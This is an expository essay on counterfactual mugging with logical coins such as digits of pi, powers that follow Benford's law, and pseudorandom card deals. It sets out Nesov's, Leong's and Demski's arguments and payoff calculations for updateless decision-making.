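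Another reply objected that quantum physics was irrelevant, since agents with limited computing power in a deterministic universe also see apparent randomness. The participant agreed that cryptography might provide the same guarantee there. For example, Omega could seal a secret number in an envelope, the agent could then name a number, and the sum of the two could determine the digit's position. If both were ordinary parties, neither could control the result. But Omega predicts choices reliably, so it could foresee the agent's number and choose its own to get the position it wanted. To prevent this, the agent would have to get its number from something that Omega can't predict.

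The other side then offered a harder case. Omega checks whether the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and rewards the agent if it is. It chose both the digits and the reward in a way that was neither random nor connected with pi. It picked the digits because people have ten fingers. It picked "reward" over "punish" by searching both words for the second, fifth or tenth letter of the alphabet and finding the E in "reward".

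The participant answered that if the story were true and verifiable, one should treat the reward as an event with probability 0.3. That would hold even for the 10th digit, which anyone can look up. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is then worth 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100, or $2,930. With a $2 reward and a $1 payment, the policy loses 10 cents on average, so the agent should refuse.

A second case, in which Omega plays whichever version of the game has the shortest description in Python, got no separate answer. It is harder to call fair because, although nobody tuned the question to the agent, the rule picks the same question every time. A very short program might well test a fact as obvious as whether 0 is even. An agent that knew the rule could work out the outcome once and know it for every game.

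The participant proposed that Omega toss a physical coin to decide whether to test the digit for oddness or evenness. This works for any fact, even one that everyone knows, such as that 2 plus 2 is 4.

| Physical coin | Omega's terms | What happens, since 2+2=4 | Result for a payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Reward if the sum is odd, request if it is even | Omega asks for $100 | −$100 |
| Tails | Reward if the sum is even, request if it is odd | Omega gives the reward | +$10,000 |

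Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to an agent that is certain that 2+2=4. After heads, Omega says it wants $100 because 2+2 is even, and the agent should pay for the same reason as in the original game. The participant concluded that when one can verify Omega's honest attempt at randomness, nobody can pump money out of a payer, so one should keep paying even when the fact is as obvious as 2+2=4.

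This follows for anyone who already pays when a physical coin lands tails. Someone who refuses there will refuse here too, because the toss determines the outcome and the arithmetic only passes it on. The conclusion also doesn't cover an Omega that always meant to ask about 2+2. There, the reasons for thinking that obvious facts differ from distant digits of pi still apply.

### A hundred offers on a hundred digits

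An agent that can't check how Omega chose a digit may still have beliefs about Omegas in general. A commenter on Dai's puzzle used this to argue against Nesov's view that the agent should keep its money. The commenter argued that about half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent with a reasonable spread of beliefs about possible Omegas does better by always paying. The commenter added that "using a prior over Omegas is cheating".

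To work through the objection with actual digits, suppose Omega makes 100 offers, one about each of the first 100 decimal digits of pi, of which 51 are even and 49 are odd. As before, when Omega works out what the agent would have done, it overwrites the agent's calculation.

| Subject of the 100 offers | Always pay | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 decimal digits | +$484,900 | $0 |
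| The 10,000th digit each time | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Digits that Omega chose for being even | −$10,000 | $0 |

The $484,900 comes from 49 digits that really are odd, so the agent doesn't have to care about worlds in which pi is different. Even one odd digit in the hundred would put a payer ahead, because the other 99 payments would cost only $9,900. The second row has the same structure as the weekly offers in *In defense of open minded UDT*.

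Nesov replied that this changes the problem. An agent that pays for the sake of the other 99 offers is coordinating with players of other games, not just with its own counterpart in the case where the digit is odd. The participant suggested looking for the decision method that does best on problems like this one. Nesov answered that refusing is best, because an agent that refuses keeps the whole pie in each case, and dividing all possible pies at once is a different problem. He would cooperate only if the case could not be isolated from others like it, and then he would want the problem restated to include them. The participant agreed.

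Nesov seems right about the hundred offers. A program that will face all of them is making an ordinary investment, much like someone in a world where Omega makes such offers all the time. But the argument can also be made with only one offer, if the agent thinks Omega could have asked about a different digit. The other 99 offers are then ones it might have received instead, and an updateless agent has a reason to count them, as it counts the heads outcome after the coin lands tails. It has to imagine only that Omega asked about the 10,001st digit, not that the 10,000th is odd.

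That is the random position again, and it needs the same support. If Omega was always going to ask about the 10,000th digit, the other offers were never possible. Nesov doesn't specify whether it was, so one can defend a spread of beliefs about Omegas as filling a gap in the story. One commenter in the 2012 thread did this for Dai's maximisers by supposing a vast number of parallel universes in which Omega plays such games. The roles would be reversed in almost exactly half of them, so the paperclip maximiser should give up control whatever the digit is. The commenter admitted having nothing useful to say about the case without those universes.

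### First digits of huge powers

Half of the digits of pi appear to be even, but a coin based on other mathematical facts can be biased. Cai, Faust and colleagues (2019), in *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics*, counted the first digits of the first billion powers of 2. Their counts for 2, 4, 6 and 8 add up to 391,100,597, so about 39.1% of these powers begin with an even digit.

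The reason is that the first digit of 2^n depends only on the fractional part of n × log₁₀ 2. The first digit is d when that fractional part is at least log₁₀ d and less than log₁₀(d + 1). As n grows, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the digit d turns up with frequency

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This is Benford's law, which set the odds in the mugging for $10 and $9. It gives 30.1% for a first digit of 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. It predicts that 391,100,584 of the billion powers start with an even digit, 13 fewer than the actual count.

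An agent that can't calculate the first digit of some huge power should therefore give "odd" a probability of about 61%. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth about $6,050, and it would still be worth about $3,850 if Omega rewarded even digits. The kind of number matters more when the amounts are close. If Omega asked for $10 and the reward were $9, paying would be worthwhile only if the probability of "odd" were above 10/19, or 52.6%, which is true for first digits of huge powers but not for digits of pi.

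An agent may not know which kind Omega uses. One commenter on the $9 version suggested asking why Omega had picked that number, and allowing for the chance that it had chosen a digit of pi. If Omega picks huge powers with probability b, the probability of "odd" is 0.5 + 0.109 × b, and paying is better if b is above about 24%.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) turns this kind of estimate into a test for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The test uses a sequence of numbers built from 3s. The first is 3^3, or 27, and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers containing that many 3s, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. A program passes if the probability it assigns to the first digit being 1 approaches 30.1% as the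 sequence continues.

A programmer can pass the test by writing the correct probability into the program, so the paper looks for a general method that arrives at it. Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and powers of 3 follow Benford's law, but there must also be no quick way to find a part of the sequence where 1 is more or less common as the first digit. The paper assumes this, and defines a set of statements as having probability p if no short, fast program can pick out a subset in which the share of true statements stays away from p.

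Omega's choice of question also picks out a subset. If Omega can calculate digits that the agent can't, it may ask only about even ones, although about half of the digits in that part of pi are odd. The agent's estimate of one half would then be wrong for the digits Omega asks about, even though it is reasonable for remote digits in general. The agent can't discover this by calculating, so it has to rely on knowing how Omega chose. When Omega draws from the first 84 digits, the agent can count the odd and even ones and needs to trust only the draw.

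## An offer made in both outcomes, and a card game with pseudorandom deals

In Nesov's game, an agent who pays never collects anything in the same outcome, so an Omega that asks only about even digits can take $100 from every payer. In December 2019, Chris Leong, who writes on LessWrong, described a game in which the agent who pays does collect in the same outcome. He had asked the forum why anyone should pay after losing the toss, and found fault with each of the usual answers. He and Slepnev then independently arrived at the same game, which Leong called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

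### Paying and collecting together

Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent how it landed. Either way, Omega asks for $100, and it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
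| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

In Nesov's game, someone who cares only about the outcome that happened has a reason to refuse after tails, because refusing saves $100. Here, an agent that always refuses gets nothing in the outcome that happened, whereas always paying would have earned it $9,900. Rigging the coin wouldn't help Omega either, since a two-headed coin would still leave everyone who always pays $9,900 richer.

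One reader objected that someone who has just seen heads does best if they refuse now but would have paid after tails, which earns the full $10,000 (the last row of the table). Leong replied that an agent who refuses because heads has already happened will also refuse after tails, for the same reason, and so gets $0. This reply applies to anyone who reasons the same way after both results. It doesn't rule out an agent built to pay only after tails, but nobody would choose to be that agent before a fair toss.

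Another reader argued that paying in Leong's game doesn't require caring about the outcome that didn't happen. If the same reasoning produces the agent's choices after heads and after tails, its decision to pay now also determines what it would have done otherwise, so it actually receives the $10,000. The reader compared this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, one in a green room and the other in a blue room, where the colour gives neither twin a reason to choose differently. On this view, an agent can consistently pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's, where paying has no real benefit. Demski similarly pointed out that an agent using evidential decision theory can update on the coin and still collect the $9,900, provided it thinks its two choices are closely enough correlated.

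Leong accepted that paying in his game doesn't commit anyone to paying in Nesov's. He still thought his game was a counterexample to the rule that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what it knows. He later conceded that the argument from the twins answers this objection too, and suggested making the game lopsided by having Omega ask for $200 after tails. This probably doesn't help, since an agent willing to pay $100 to get $10,000 will usually pay $200 as well.

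He later preferred a version with a threat. Omega asks for $1 and does $1 million in damage if it predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always refuses loses $1 million whichever way the coin lands, and one that always pays loses $1. This makes the loss from ignoring the other outcome more vivid, but the reader's explanation of why one should pay still applies.

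### The same game with a digit of pi

Leong at first assumed the game couldn't work with a mathematical fact, since the 10,000th digit of pi couldn't have been odd. In 2020 he changed his mind. Like Nesov, he reasoned that a deterministic coin couldn't have landed differently either, and that Omega only has to work out what the agent's program does when told something false.

In the new version, Omega tells the agent the digit and asks for $100 whatever its parity. Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if told the opposite parity. An agent that always pays therefore gains $9,900, even though the digit is 8 and could not have been anything else.

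The agent no longer needs to decide how much weight to give the odd case before it can compare always paying with always refusing. If p is the probability of an odd digit, always paying is worth

(1 − p) × $9,900 + p × $9,900 = $9,900

for every p. Demski's note *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls cases like this all-upside, because the agent gains in the very situation it is in. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and so whether paying is better depends on the probabilities it started with. Demski considers the all-upside cases much more objective when the uncertainty is about mathematics, since it is unclear what those starting probabilities should be.

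But the starting probabilities matter again if the agent can choose to pay only when the digit is odd. That policy is worth (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100, which is more than $9,900 when p is below 1/101, the same threshold as in Nesov's game. An agent that starts out almost certain that the digit is even should therefore refuse the real request and plan to pay in the case it considers nearly impossible. However, even an agent that is completely certain gives up only $100 by always paying.

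The comparison with other policies also depends on how Omega imagines the counterfactual. Leong's Omega changes only the message, so an agent that calculates the digit can pay only when the message is false, and collect $10,000 for free. A reader had suggested a similar policy for the coin. If Omega imagines the other result by giving the coin a physically impossible spin, an agent watching closely can pay only when it sees that spin. Leong answered that Omega can toss the coin out of sight. That doesn't help with a digit of pi, because an agent with a laptop can calculate it.

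If Omega also overwrites the agent's calculation, this agent never pays and gets nothing. As in Nesov's game, relying on one's own calculation is better only if Omega is more than 99% likely to leave it unchanged.

An agent that always pays or always refuses doesn't need to know any of this, because it gives the same answer whatever Omega changes. So Leong's comparison between these two agents still holds when a digit replaces the coin. But nobody can say what an agent that sometimes pays will earn until someone specifies what Omega changes.

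### A low card kept hidden

In a comment on the pi version, Demski suggested replacing Omega with an ordinary player, as in a game from the end of *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief.

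In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant consider a game that will be played only once, in which Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can tell that a hidden card must be high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
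| Show only a low card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |

Demski and Garrabrant treat this as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. A low card corresponds to being asked to pay, since keeping quiet costs Alice 25¢. A high card corresponds to being rewarded, since being someone who keeps quiet saves her 75¢. Before the deal, she would want to commit visibly to never showing her card.

Demski expected fewer objections to this game because good poker players have to reason in this way. The game also removes a difficulty about the predictor. When Bob sees no card, he weighs two ordinary possibilities and doesn't have to suppose anything he knows to be false.

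Leong agreed that Bob always predicts something coherent, but said that in a single game there is no real reason to hide a low card unless Bob is a pretty powerful predictor. To work out how good Bob has to be, suppose he identifies Alice's policy correctly with probability c and trusts his own judgement completely.

- If Alice never shows her card, she loses 25¢ when Bob is right about her. When he is wrong, he takes her silence for a high card and she loses $1.
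- If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those. On a high card she loses $1 when Bob is right about her and 25¢ when he is wrong.

Keeping quiet has the lower average loss when c is above 7/9, or about 78%. This threshold is well below Omega's reliability, but higher than the original game requires. With Nesov's amounts, being a payer would be better even if Omega were right only 51% of the time. The card game's advantage is that everyone understands what Bob is trying to predict.

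### Letting a generator deal the cards

Demski brings in mathematical uncertainty by dealing the card with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number into a long sequence that looks random. If both players know the program and the starting number, the card is a logical coin, which either of them could work out with enough computing time. Demski stipulates that neither can predict it. A fact is then hard enough if these two players can't work it out before they have to act.

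Dealing the cards with a pseudorandom generator leaves open the refuser's question about Nesov's digit. When Alice sees a low card, she knows it was mathematically impossible for the program to deal her a high one, but she still has to decide whether to lose 25¢ because of how she would have done with a high card.

Now suppose that one of the players can break the generator, meaning that they can calculate the card.

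| Who can calculate the card | Never show | Show only a low card |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 25¢ | 50¢ |
| Alice, after the deal | 25¢ | 50¢ |
| Bob, after stating his probability | 25¢ | 50¢ |
| Bob, before stating his probability | 50¢ | 50¢ |

Alice gains nothing from the calculation, because she has already seen the card. It could hurt her, though, if proving that the card had to be low leads her to show it. If Bob understands her, he will expect this and treat a hidden card as high, and she will be back to losing 50¢ on average.

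It matters much more whether Bob can calculate the card before he answers. If he can, he states 0 for a low card and 1 for a high one whatever Alice does, so hiding a low card doesn't change her result. The relevant test of hardness is therefore whether Bob can work out the card in time. Alice has a reason to keep quiet if he can't, even when the card is as obvious to her as 1+1=2, but she has none if only Bob can work it out.

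Alice may not know whether Bob can break the generator in time. If he does so with probability k, never showing her card costs her 25 + 25k cents on average, while showing low cards still costs 50 cents. Never showing her card is better unless she is certain that he will succeed.

That is useful because nobody has proved that any pseudorandom generator is unbreakable. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought this was the main problem with logical coins and illustrated it with a small model of the mugging. The agent searches for short proofs, Omega can use medium-length proofs, and settling the coin takes a long one. The agent finds a short proof that paying leads to −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, and it pays. But it can't work out what refusing would lead to. As far as it can prove, a medium-length proof might settle the coin, in which case Omega could derive that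 any agent would have paid, and would reward everyone. The agent therefore pays only because it has no estimate of what refusing would bring. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to find out how the coin fell is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to settle.

The reply was that experience, or the assumptions that cryptographers rely on, can let an agent guess that a coin is hard. An agent with no grounds for such a guess is right to allow for the coin being easy. Alice does this when she puts a number on k.

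The same discussion includes a coin that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Quick checks, such as dividing by small primes, can shift the odds without settling the answer, and Demski saw no clear rule for how many an agent should run before judging the gamble. In the card game, the number of checks doesn't change Alice's best choice if both players run the same ones. Suppose the card is high when the number is prime, and the checks leave a probability h that it is. Never showing the card costs Alice h² dollars, while showing low cards costs her h dollars on average. Since h² is less than h when h is between 0 and 1, she should not show her card until a check settles whether it is high. At h = 10%, never showing it costs 1¢ and showing low cards costs 10¢ on average. There is no threshold like Nesov's 1/101, because Bob's estimate falls along with the odds of a high card.

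### One offer or many

Leong and Demski also had a long exchange under Leong's original question about why anyone should pay. Demski answered that people work out how to make decisions before they face them. Someone thinking about counterfactual mugging now hasn't lost a toss yet, and from that position paying does better on average. Leong thought this was circular, because the average includes the outcome that didn't happen, and they were arguing about whether that outcome should count. He accepted the argument for offers that an agent will meet in the future, but he wanted a reason to pay in a single offer that Omega had set up before the agent could think about it.

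Demski doubted that a single offer can be judged by itself, especially when it involves mathematics. Someone facing a coin toss can be expected to know how to reason about it, but an agent that is uncertain about mathematics is still learning how to reason. It has to answer a new problem by learning from similar ones, though it doesn't need to have met those in the world. While a logical inductor thinks about one question, it trains itself on many others, much as someone who knows the rules of chess can improve by playing out games in their head. Demski said that if an agent had nothing to learn from, any behaviour would be reasonable.

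He added that, in the logical version, more time to think can hurt an agent that acts on everything it works out. One therefore can't define the right answer as whatever the agent would conclude from its starting information after unlimited thought.

Leong replied that an agent can learn about an offer by watching others face it, or from a source it trusts. If repeated cases help us understand learning, we can study a few of them first and then come back to the single offer. He also described a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks the agent to have its hand cut off and would have saved its life had the coin landed differently. Leong thought anyone would be very tempted to keep the hand, and asked why a commitment the agent never made should matter.

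Demski compared this to losing a hand to save someone who would take the same risk for you. The comparison gives the sacrifice some appeal, but the person you save exists, whereas the only beneficiary in Leong's case is a version of the agent that never existed.

They disagreed less about the verdict than about how to justify it. Leong also thought people should reason updatelessly, but he preferred to justify this with his own game, which he saw as a mathematical result that needs few assumptions. Demski warned that many parts of his argument from commitment fail for agents with limited computing power, the only agents for which a digit of pi can serve as a coin.

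Demski's position also allows agents to vary a lot. He thought it sensible to refuse on the first digit of pi, and he wouldn't call an agent right or wrong for paying or refusing on the fifth. His firm requirement was that an agent shouldn't refuse forever, though he added that refusing for a really long time "feels not so good". An agent that refuses offers about each of the first 100 decimal digits gives up the $484,900 that a payer would collect, and one that refuses on each of the first million gives up nearly $5 billion. Both would still meet the requirement if they paid on every later digit.
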